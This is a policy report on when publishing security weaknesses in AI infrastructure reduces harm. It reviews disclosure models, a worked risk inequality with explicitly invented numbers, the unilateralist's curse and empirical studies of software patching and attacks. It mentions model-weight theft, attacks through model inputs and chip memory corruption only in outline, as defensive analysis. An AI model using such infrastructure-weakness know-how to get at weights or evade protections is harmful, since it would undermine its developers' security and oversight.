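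Published research has made some progress towards a standard. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft defined five levels of security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turned the highest level into draft requirements, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, NIST put that draft and RAND's work on a standard for the third level on the programme of a workshop on data centre security (NIST, 2026). This work is still some way from a mandatory standard. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), also from July 2026, found no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres.

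### When a warning is any use to defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers defenders as well as attackers. For defenders, they first ask whether the published information was already known or would have been discovered anyway. A warning is redundant if a technology can be misused in only one obvious way, but valuable if it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. They note that defenders may well make the discovery first when they are large technology companies with many researchers of their own. A small operator would therefore probably learn more than Google would from a paper on data centre security.

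Another factor is whether an effective fix exists. A superficial change can remove some weaknesses, but others are fundamental to how the system works. Detecting the attack may be enough, or the attack may overwhelm any defence. Finally, someone has to spread the fix and pay for it. The owner of a website can change its code in one place, but a fix that requires thousands of people to replace hardware will spread slowly, if at all. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem.

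For software flaws, the answers to these questions usually favor publication. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers download it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with locks, whose flaws are harder to fix.

Many offices, schools and apartment buildings have master-keyed locks, where each door has its own key and a master key opens all of them. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, applied code-breaking methods to these locks and found that anyone with the key to one door could work out the master key. He told owners in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) that no simple measure would completely prevent this, short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. He had spent several months quietly informing locksmiths, the police and security specialists, and went public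 when he saw signs that the details were circulating among criminals anyway.

Publication can help defenders when the sellers of a product know about a weakness but the people who bear the risk don't. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) says he was told that locksmiths had known about the attack for more than fifty years and had never warned their customers. Designs that resisted it existed, but they sold poorly because buyers didn't know why they might want one. The same could easily happen in AI infrastructure, where a chip vendor may know about a weakness that the data centre operator doesn't, or an operator may know about one that its tenants don't.

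Most of the locksmiths who sent Blaze angry letters said both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought this was a contradiction, but it isn't quite one. If locksmiths and professional burglars already knew the method but a tenant with a grudge did not, publishing it could still help the tenant a lot.

Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, offered a better defence of the locksmiths. He reported that most people in physical security think users aren't the best judges of the threats they face, and he was wary of forcing expensive locks on people who don't need them. This argument may hold for a typical tenant. It is less convincing for the owners of high-value buildings, whom Blaze particularly urged to reconsider their locks and who could hardly judge a threat that nobody had told them about.

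The warning was much more useful to people who hadn't bought their locks yet. Those who already had the locks could do little more than take partial measures, such as splitting one large system into several so that a stolen master key would open fewer doors.

### How fast each layer can be repaired

Some layers of AI infrastructure can be repaired quickly, like software, while others are slow to replace, like locks. Serving software is the quickest to repair, but even there the results are uneven. When CybersecAsia followed up on the copied flaw that Oligo found, Nvidia, Meta and a smaller company had fixed their versions. One project remained unpatched, another had an incomplete fix, and a third still had the flaw in an older component. Since other teams had fixed the same mistake, the remaining gaps probably had more to do with attention than with engineering difficulty.

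A developer that hosts its own model can easily give every user a new filter at once, but there may be no complete fix for flaws in the model's behaviour. Guo and Tomlinson say that changing a model isn't enough to deal with attacks through its inputs, and that defenders also need access controls and filters around it. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of malicious content an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

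Such flaws seem to be a small minority of the published ones. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 2,888 reported flaws in 230 open-source components for language models. Five researchers reviewed them by hand and found only 116 specific to language models, including 41 in which a model was directly involved. Those 41 tended to be more severe than the others, and flaws of this kind were much harder for automated repair programs to fix. The reports came from a single platform that collects flaws in open-source AI software, so the proportions may differ for commercial systems. Still, most reported AI flaws are probably ordinary software bugs that can be patched in the usual way.

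Chips present the opposite problem, since engineers may know the fix but be unable to deliver it. A vendor can update firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware, but cleaning up after an attack is harder. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. If the weakness is in the chip's design, the owner may have to wait for a new chip. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, and that data centre companies must approach vendors during the chip's design.

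Secret chip designs also hold back independent researchers, who according to IAPS struggle to study whether AI chips leak information through their power use or other emissions. They still sometimes find weaknesses, as when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in a 2025 paper that an attacker could corrupt the memory of AI chips and badly reduce a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson include the paper in their list of threats, so the attack reached people drafting federal guidance within about a year of publication, which is quick for hardware.

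The main obstacle to fixing power and cooling systems is that the data centre has to keep running. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, describes upgrades to older data centres that crews must carry out during operation, around old equipment and with outdated documentation. It is discussing modernisation for AI rather than security, but an engineer replacing a vulnerable control system would face the same conditions. Guidance is also behind. Guo and Tomlinson's draft excludes power and cooling controls, which NIST is covering in a separate project.

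A site's layout is the slowest thing to change. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the requirements that companies must plan years ahead and can't add at short notice. If the weakness is that too much computing is concentrated in too few places, the only real fix is to build elsewhere. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends more data centres for this reason, and says they will require faster growth in energy generation and permit reform. A weakness of this kind, once published, could remain open to attack for most of a decade.

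### Warning before construction

Owners of infrastructure layers that are slow to change can make changes cheaply only before they build. IAPS says that including security features from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way to have them. Guo and Tomlinson say that early inclusion also lowers the cost of repairs. The Security Industry Association says that when builders cut security from the budget, retrofits usually add the cost back later. None of the three measures the difference in cost, so the size of the saving is unknown, though some saving is very likely.

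Early warnings can also make a measure worth buying for the operator despite the externality. Suppose the measure in the earlier example, which is worth $4 million to the operator, costs $10 million as a retrofit but only $3 million at the design stage. An operator who reads the warning before construction will buy the measure without any pressure from customers or regulators, but one who reads it afterwards won't, and may leave the weakness in place for the life of the building.

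Much AI infrastructure has yet to be designed. According to IAPS, American data centre companies raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The security firm Lava Labs found that companies are building AI data centres faster than they are securing them, SecurityWeek reports. Plans for older data centres are not much help, because an AI data centre has to work as one enormous machine rather than a collection of separate servers. The Security Industry Association says builders often reuse old specifications anyway, which leads to mistakes such as cameras mounted too high to recognise faces.

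A good published design could replace those specifications. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre for running finished models, which companies could build now with proven technology, although its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for most uses. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their first draft concentrates on the parts that take longest to build or buy, because a company can't add these in six months unless it has already started on them.

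Designers who start early risk guessing wrong. The draft proposes keeping the machines that hold a model's weights in a single facility and limiting how much data can leave it. Its open questions include whether these restrictions would make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft is already linking data centres in different places for that purpose. A company that followed the draft today might therefore build a very secure facility that it can't use as it wants, though waiting could mean having to retrofit the security later.

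Attackers can also read a warning meant for future builders and use it against existing facilities with the same flaw. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends partly on how many such facilities already exist and how many are still planned, and partly on what the author chooses to describe. Thiergart and colleagues mostly describe what a secure facility needs, and say much less about where existing ones fall short. A list of requirements is almost as useful to a builder as a list of failures, but much less useful to an attacker trying to get into an existing facility.

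## Models of when publishing reduces expected harm

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, published a model of when each of two slogans about secrecy holds. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model.

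### Software patches and convoy routes

Swire rates a disclosure on how much it helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and on how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. He rates each effect as either high or low, which gives four cases.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
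| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military |

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is at one end of the model. Swire explains in *Transparency in Jeopardy*, a 2007 book review, that publicising a flaw in such software helps programmers write a patch quickly and alerts users that they need it, while attackers learn little. The military case is at the other end, because revealing a convoy's route helps the enemy and does nothing for the ships. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from nuclear engineering, where the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build a better bunker.

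A warning about an unpatched flaw in software that many AI companies run would fall under information sharing, because it could greatly help both attackers and defenders. The street address of a well-known data centre is in the public domain, and publishing it again makes little difference to anyone.

The difference between the two poles comes largely from how often an attacker can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the argument, imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but one who survives will step around it next time and may tell others where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by digging several pits, or by filling some in and digging new ones between attacks. Software makers are in a worse position, since attackers can probe a mass-market program repeatedly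 with little effort and share what they learn.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance. An attacker can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, so keeping the camera secret remains useful even against repeated attacks. By this reasoning, a company loses more by publishing how it watches for theft of its model weights than by publishing how its serving software checks requests, because outsiders can test those checks themselves.

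The value of disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military because it can tell its friends from its enemies and order its own people to fix things. Disclosure does more good when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody who can make them act. AI infrastructure includes both cases. A large company that runs its own data centres can send a confidential instruction to every site manager, but nobody can do that for everyone who has copied open-source serving software.

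Swire thinks the open-source view is wrong even for some software. The view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people, and at least one of these assumptions is often false. The third was false for the flaw that Oligo found, because Meta's public patch did not reach the projects that had copied Meta's code.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that computer scientists' slogan against relying on obscurity always allowed for some secrets. Cryptographers keep their keys secret and assume that the enemy knows the design, because they can easily change a key and can calculate how hard it is to guess. A convoy commander can't do this and has to rely on a secret route. This seems right, and it suggests a useful check on complaints about publication. If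 publishing a report on a data centre's layout would be disastrous, the operator was relying on a secret that it can't change and that a contractor or former employee could reveal just as easily.

The model is hard to apply because it requires estimating what attackers know and learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that Swire had underrated this difficulty, and that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions. It is also hard to know how well attackers trade information with each other. Swire agreed in his reply that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn.

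### Who goes looking for weaknesses

Swire treats the attackers and defenders as given. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, let them choose which systems to examine. In their model, good hackers report the weaknesses they find and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker picks a system to search, or none, and the chance of being the first to find a weakness depends on the hacker's skill relative to the others searching the same system. Skill has the same distribution in both groups, but bad hackers tend to gain more from finding a weakness. A closed system takes more resources to examine than an open one.

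Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to find a weakness first in a closed system than in an open one. The effort of getting into a closed system deters hackers who expect only a modest reward, and most of those are good hackers. The number of hackers need not be very large. If the expected number examining a system is five, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1 percent.

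The result requires that at least some good hackers can examine the open system for free. If examining it costs everyone even a little, the result isn't guaranteed, although Park and Park think open systems would still be safer in practice. Free examination is realistic for serving software that anyone can download, but much less so for an expensive AI chip, and nobody can test a data centre's fences without the owner's permission. The theorem is therefore a good argument for openness in software but a weak one for hardware and physical security. It also concerns openness before anyone has found a weakness, so it doesn't settle whether an author who has already found one should publish it.

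### Shapiro and Siegel's race

Shapiro and Siegel come closer to the author's problem. They object that what they consider the usual argument for government secrecy leaves out weaknesses that neither side has found yet, and the possibility that information makes a defence better. On that argument, the government does best to say nothing, because it knows how valuable each target is and terrorists, who don't, will often pick the wrong one.

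Besides general and target-specific information, Shapiro and Siegel identify a third type, organisational information, which is what a government knows about how terrorists operate. It can help terrorists find weaknesses in their own organisation. The US Defense Department's Harmony database holds more than a million captured documents of this kind, and researchers used the substantial number that the government released to identify weaknesses common to covert organisations. A list of failed plots would be a harder case. Each group knows only about its own failures, so the list would teach all of them something, but without it researchers can't tell whether a year with few attacks was due to good policing or to terrorists' own decisions. Shapiro and Siegel would release organisational information whenever society can make better use of it than terrorists can, which they think is usually so.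 An AI company's account of how intruders tried to steal its model weights, and how it caught them, would count as organisational information.

They separate the other two types because general information affects the search for weaknesses, while target-specific information affects what happens after the government finds them.

In this model, the government and terrorists race to find a limited number of weaknesses, and each side knows only some of them at the start. The government decides how much general information to release, and the more it releases, the faster both sides find the rest. Terrorists who keep searching may find a better target, but searching uses up resources and gives the government time to find and defend the same weaknesses. Once waiting is no longer worth it, the terrorists attack the best target they have found.

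The outcome depends mainly on which side searches more efficiently. If the government is much faster, terrorists may not bother to search, and they will rarely hit a valuable target. If the terrorists are much faster, any release is a mistake. In between, release becomes more attractive as the government's advantage grows. Shapiro and Siegel think this advantage is normally large, because publishing lets a government draw on researchers across society, while small underground groups have almost no capacity for research. They name al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s and the Provisional IRA in the rural Republic of Ireland as exceptions that were safe enough to do some research.

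This reasoning applies only partly to AI infrastructure. The attackers include foreign intelligence services, which can do research about as well as anyone. The model also assumes that the government can defend a weakness soon after finding it, which is reasonable for software but doubtful for a chip design or a site's layout. If the defenders find a weakness first but need five years to remove it, finding it first may not help them much.

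### Defending the weaknesses already found

Shapiro and Siegel's second model begins after the search ends. The government divides its guards and money among the sites it knows to be vulnerable and decides what to reveal about each. The terrorists observe these choices for the sites they know about and attack wherever they expect to gain most.

When there is only one site, revealing its weakness makes terrorists more likely to know about it but also helps defenders protect the site. Releasing the information is right when the added protection outweighs the added risk. Shapiro and Siegel would therefore always release it when terrorists probably know already and the protective gains are large, and never release it when terrorists probably don't know and the gains are small.

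They suggest rough ways to judge both. If a passer-by could see the weakness, or a directed internet search would turn it up, terrorists probably know about it. For example, anyone can see that trains carry volatile chemicals close to the US Capitol, but discovering that airport detectors missed a certain class of explosive would take substantial research. The gains from publishing are likely to be small when most of the harm comes directly from the attack, as with a bomb on an aircraft, and larger when the harm comes from disruption that spreads, because analysts may find a cheap way to add a backup. A data centre outage causes the second kind of harm. Theft of model weights fits neither category, since a backup doesn't help once a thief has a copy.

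When there are several sites, protecting one can lead terrorists to attack another, just as some Mexican car thieves moved to other states. The government has to set a threshold for each site and release information about it only if the chance that terrorists already know that information exceeds the threshold. The threshold is lower for sites where releasing information improves defence more.

Adding a budget to the model strengthens the case for release, because information that makes one site cheaper to defend frees money for the others. For example, publishing a pathogen's genome could speed up vaccine development, and a government with a vaccine can spend less on stockpiles of preventive medicine. The more money a government has for defence, the more it gains from using it well, so Shapiro and Siegel conclude that bigger budgets should bring more openness. They note that between 2002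 and 2008 the United States greatly increased both its spending and its secrecy.

All this assumes that the government seeks to maximise social welfare. Shapiro and Siegel say that real officials differ, because an official who released information about a place that terrorists then attacked would expect to be blamed. A large share of the security officials they surveyed admitted to weighing that risk. Shapiro and Siegel also treat the government and the rest of society as a single player, so their model leaves out whether a warning reaches the right people and whether those people act on it. These are two of the biggest uncertainties for privately owned data centres.

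Organisations that publish reports on AI infrastructure aren't welfare-maximising governments either. Think tanks want attention and security companies want customers, and publishing usually brings more of both. A firm may also keep quiet for commercial reasons. Swire took this up in a later article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separates a firm's security motive for disclosure from its wish to beat its competitors.

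### An inequality and three cases

When publication helps both attackers and defenders, Swire's high and low ratings can't determine whether publishing reduces expected harm. A simple formula can, given numerical estimates. The formula below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take one attacker and one weakness. Let q be the chance that the attacker already knows of the weakness, and u the chance that publication gives usable knowledge to an attacker who doesn't. Let f₀ be the chance of a timely fix without publication and f₁ the chance with it, where "timely" means before the attacker could strike. The danger is that the attacker knows and the weakness is still open. Publishing lowers that risk when

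[q + (1 − q)u](1 − f₁) < q(1 − f₀).

The left side is the risk with publication and the right side is the risk without it.

For a flaw in widely used serving software, let q be 0.5, u 0.6, f₀ 0.2 and f₁ 0.9. The risk is 0.08 with publication and 0.40 without, so the author should publish. This holds even if every attacker could use the publication (u = 1), because the 0.9 chance of a fix after publication would keep the risk at 0.10.

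Suppose a physical weakness is slow to repair and a weak attacker probably hasn't thought of it, so that q is 0.2, u is 0.3, f₀ is 0.05 and f₁ is 0.2. Publication quadruples the chance of a timely fix but raises the risk from 0.19 to 0.35, so the author should not publish. With the other values fixed, publication would reduce the risk only if f₁ were above about 0.57, which would be hard to achieve for a building. It would also be hard to make the text harmless enough to justify publication, because u would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.05.

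If the attacker is a state that almost certainly knows of the weakness already, q rises to 0.95 and everything else stays the same. Publishing then lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.77, so the author should publish. The state will probably still find the weakness unfixed, but it would learn very little from the publication.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see why the answers differ. Publishing lowers risk when

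(1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀) < q/[q + (1 − q)u].

The left side is now the chance of no timely fix after publication divided by the chance before it. The right side is the chance that an attacker who knows after publication already knew before. For the physical weakness, the left side is 0.84 in both cases, while the right side is 0.45 for the weak attacker and 0.98 for the state. The two sides are equal when q is about 0.62. An author who defends publishing such a weakness on the grounds that states already know about it therefore needs to be fairly confident that they do. The history of al-Qaeda's weapons programme and the Smyth Report is a reason not to assume that even serious attackers have thought of everything.

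### Warning the owner privately

The author can also warn only the owner. This option adds the chance that a private warning leads to a timely fix and the chance that the warning leaks and gives an attacker usable knowledge. Suppose the chance of a fix is 0.7 for the software flaw and 0.15 for the physical weakness, and the chance of a harmful leak is 0.02 for both. The risks are then as follows.

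| Case | Say nothing | Warn privately | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Physical weakness, weak attacker | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Physical weakness, state | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A private warning is only slightly better than silence against the weak attacker, and it would be slightly worse if the chance of a harmful leak were 0.05. Shapiro and Siegel likewise point out that every new holder of the information adds some risk.

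General information is harder to share privately because officials may not know which experts to ask, as with the border fingerprint checks. Some agencies avoid this problem by letting researchers come to them. The US Census Bureau publishes its survey forms but not the individual answers, so researchers can work out what data exist and propose projects. Nothing similar existed for counterterrorism when Shapiro and Siegel wrote, because outsiders couldn't know what the government knew.

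A publication deadline can push a reluctant owner to act. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models, describes a model in which a coordinator sets a date for disclosing a flaw and the vendor chooses when to patch it. In that model, an intermediate deadline is best for society because it forces the vendor to patch sooner. In the terms used here, the threat of publication raises the chance of a fix before u has any effect. The threat can't do much if the fix requires a five-year building programme, and if the author publishes anyway, the weak attacker learns of a weakness that is still open.

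### Several attackers at once

The formula's most serious simplification is that it has only one attacker. A published report can reach both the state and the weak group. If one of each is interested in the physical weakness, the risks in the table add up to 1.09 for silence, 0.99 for a private warning and 1.12 for publication, so the private warning is best.

But the weak group may be unable to do much with what it knows. Suppose it could carry out the attack one time in ten, and the state nine times in ten. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.83 with silence, 0.75 with a private warning and 0.73 with publication, so publication is now slightly better. With three weak groups instead of one, the private warning is better again, at 0.78 compared with 0.80 for publication. None of these differences is large enough to rely on, because the inputs can only be rough estimates. The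 amount of harm from each attack would matter too, since a state that copies a model's weights does a different kind of damage from a group that cuts off the power.

The formula also treats the attacker's knowledge and the fix as independent. Publication may lead an attacker to exploit a weakness sooner, so that a fix that would have come in time comes too late. The formula covers only one weakness at one site, so it leaves out attackers who move elsewhere and companies that read the warning before they build. Leaving out those companies makes publication look worse than it is, possibly by a lot while so many data centres are still being planned. The formula also excludes benefits outside security, such as scientific progress and the public's ability to hold companies to account.

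### The unilateralist's curse

The models so far assume that a single author decides whether to publish. Often, though, several groups find the same weakness at about the same time, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such groups together publish too much, even if they all mean well.

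In this model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If publishing would do harm and each group has a chance p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N independent groups publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For ten groups, each with a 10 percent chance of error, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, each group would have to cut its chance of error to about 1 percent.

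The most optimistic estimate decides whether a finding is published, and that estimate gets further above the truth as the number of groups grows. The curse hardly affects findings that ought to be published, since it makes little difference if a few groups are too cautious. It would also be weaker if the groups weren't independent. Ten think tanks that read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all judged identically, the chance of publication would be 10 percent again.

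The paper's best historical example is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s probably only four governments knew it, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was shielding a security elite from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the magazine was wrong.

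"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a principle under which groups that could each act alone become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. The groups might talk to each other, but that is awkward when the finding is itself the hazard, because they would have to reveal it to discuss it, and they may not know who else has it.

A group can also correct for the curse by itself, by asking whether it would still favor publishing if it knew that every other group had decided against it. Its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, where the typical error is 1, each of two groups should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, rather than more than zero. With four groups, the threshold is 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, because they rarely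 have such well-defined numbers.

The remaining suggestion is that groups keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although nobody would accept that rule. Majority votes do better, and a group that can't arrange one can try to guess the result. Existing institutions sometimes make the decision instead. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and take outside advice on risky ones. Such an agreement would not cover a think tank or security company that publishes on its own website.

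A vote among groups that have a finding leans towards publication, because groups that considered the line of research too dangerous to start won't have the finding. The vote would also exclude the owners who would have to pay for repairs and the people an attack would hurt.

A more general objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have improved history, which *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, treats as a serious weakness. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures used to make people too timid, so the curse may have brought them closer to acting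 as often as they should. Those pressures look weak in AI security research, where publishing a striking attack is a good way to get noticed, so the curse is probably a bigger problem there than it was for Ellsberg.

### "Someone else will publish it"

The same arithmetic seems to support an author's claim that staying silent would prevent very little harm. If nine other groups each have a 10 percent chance of publishing, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one will.

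But the numbers support Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, that authors should decide as they would want the whole field to, more than one might expect. In the case of the physical weakness and the weak attacker, publishing raises the risk from 0.19 to 0.35. If the author stays silent but there is a 61 percent chance that someone else publishes the same thing, the risk is about 0.29, which is still lower than 0.35. The chance that others will publish makes silence less useful, but it can't make a harmful publication beneficial unless the author's version would be better for defenders than theirs.

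An author may therefore have a good reason to publish first if they can add a fix that the others don't have, but not if they only want the credit. However, the less one author's silence matters, the more easily a small private benefit outweighs it. If all ten authors reason this way, the chance that someone publishes rises from 65 percent to 100 percent.

After OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They did show that withholding the model could not keep it from a capable team, but their release also gave a working copy to people who could never have built one.

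Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same rule to the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. This can be true of each of fifty papers that together take a reader from a vague idea to a working method. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that authors judge the whole line of research and where it is likely to lead, instead of the single paper. For a report on AI infrastructure, the u in the inequality should then cover both the report's text and the follow-up work it is likely to prompt, and f₁ should include any defences that come out of that work.

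## What happened after software flaws were published

For ordinary software, researchers have measured rough counterparts of u and f₁. Vendors date their patches, public catalogues record when notices appeared, and decoy computers log attacks, so economists can compare flaws that became public early, late, or with a patch ready. Much of this work is about twenty years old and none of it is a controlled experiment, but no other field has better evidence on the effects of publication.

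### The life of a flaw

Someone discovers a flaw and, if well-meaning, reports it to the vendor, which writes a patch. A public notice then announces the flaw, usually under a number in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws. Somebody may write an exploit. Owners install the patch at different times, and each stays exposed until they do.

Attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it before any public notice, which makes it a zero-day. In open-source software, the patch often becomes public before the notice. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws with patches on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had posted the fix before the notice in 97.1 percent of cases, and the median gap was 18 days. In that time, an attentive attacker could learn about the flaw from the patch, while most owners of affected systems had no reason to look at it.

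Many of the dates in a flaw's history never become public. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct the timelines of 3,758 exploited flaws from open records. They could date the public notice for 98 percent of the flaws but a patch for only 16 percent. They couldn't find out when the vendor first heard about any of them. The dates when owners installed the patch aren't public either, although f₁ depends on them.

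### How vendors responded

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of vendors. It combined records from the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. The study compared vendors working on a patch before the flaw became public with vendors doing so afterwards. It used a statistical model that estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so.

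Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study behind that estimate, put the increase at 137 percent and found that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch stayed constant over time, those two figures would be consistent with the average wait falling from about 50 days to about 21. That is a large reduction, but the flaw would still be public and unpatched for about three weeks on average.

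Vendors also fixed flaws faster when the flaws were severe, and when the CERT Coordination Center had handled them. The 2006 version suggests that the centre's involvement may have helped because it communicated better with vendors and its analysis was valuable. If so, a think tank that publishes a warning without such contacts would probably get a weaker response.

Nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random, so the estimate depends on how well the model adjusts for differences between the two groups. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, replotted the economists' available data from 2001 to 2003 as a simple curve of how long flaws went unpatched. The curve did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This doesn't refute the study, because if discoverers tended to report the worst flaws privately and vendors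 fixed those first, a simple curve would show faster patching for privately reported flaws even if publicity helped. But the study's result does seem to depend on the adjustments.

Its finding that open-source vendors patch faster is also in doubt. The article *Is open source security a myth* compared 17 widely used packages and found no significant difference between open and closed software.

*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that vendors lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products. Publicity therefore shifts some of the externality onto vendors, which is a plausible reason for them to hurry.

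Vendors can patch a flaw faster without making their software safer in general. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, wrote that there was no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors produce more secure software, and some anecdotal evidence that it doesn't. He also doubted that finding flaws improved software enough to outweigh the drawbacks of disclosing them. The later work on patch times only partly addresses these doubts, because it measures how quickly vendors fix flaws, not whether they introduce fewer.

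### How attackers responded

*Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study of zero-day attacks by Bilge and Dumitras, found that the volume of attacks rose by up to a factor of 100,000 after the flaws were disclosed. The two researchers worked for the antivirus company Symantec and used data from customers who had agreed to share it. They searched the data for attacks on flaws that became public only later and identified 18, of which 11 had previously gone undetected (The Register, 2012). According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the sample covered 11 million computers, and the attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days.

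The "up to" figure describes the most extreme of only 18 cases. The method also misses any zero-day that nobody ever disclosed. And since a notice, a patch and an exploit often appear close together, comparing attacks before and after disclosure can't separate their effects. Still, a change this large is unlikely to be a measurement artifact. An attacker with a secret flaw has good reason to use it sparingly, since every use risks discovery. Once the flaw is public, that reason disappears and other attackers can use it too. Some attackers had these flaws for most of a year before disclosure, but most of those who attacked afterward probably did not have them until then.

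Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, followed individual flaws over time. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which make attacks easy to tell from normal traffic. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly selected flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. At any time, each flaw was either still secret (identified from later records), public without a patch, or public with one.

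Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per decoy per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per decoy per day. The first figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and nearly all of it comes from the first three, each with a standard error about as large as the estimate.

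In a more detailed model that includes the time since the notice and since the patch, attacks jump when a flaw becomes public and then gradually decline. A patch for a flaw that is already public cuts attacks sharply, but a patch that is itself the first public sign of a flaw brings a spike in attacks. The first attack came on average 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days if there was one. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers learn from patches how a flaw works. They add that attackers would have little reason to use a patched flaw unless they expected many owners to be slow to install the patch.

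These results depend on the method. In a simpler model that left out timing, patched flaws drew more attacks than public flaws without a patch, the reverse of the detailed model's result. The detailed model also predicts dozens of attacks per honeypot per day for a typical attacked flaw, although the recorded averages across all flaws were below one, so the direction of its estimated effects is more believable than their size. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws in the periods studied. Honeypots count attempted attacks, not damage, and they can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation or carried out by its own staff.

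A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the vendor or security companies hear first. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack on any given day was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same, because the attacks also ended sooner. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slightly lower total under full disclosure.

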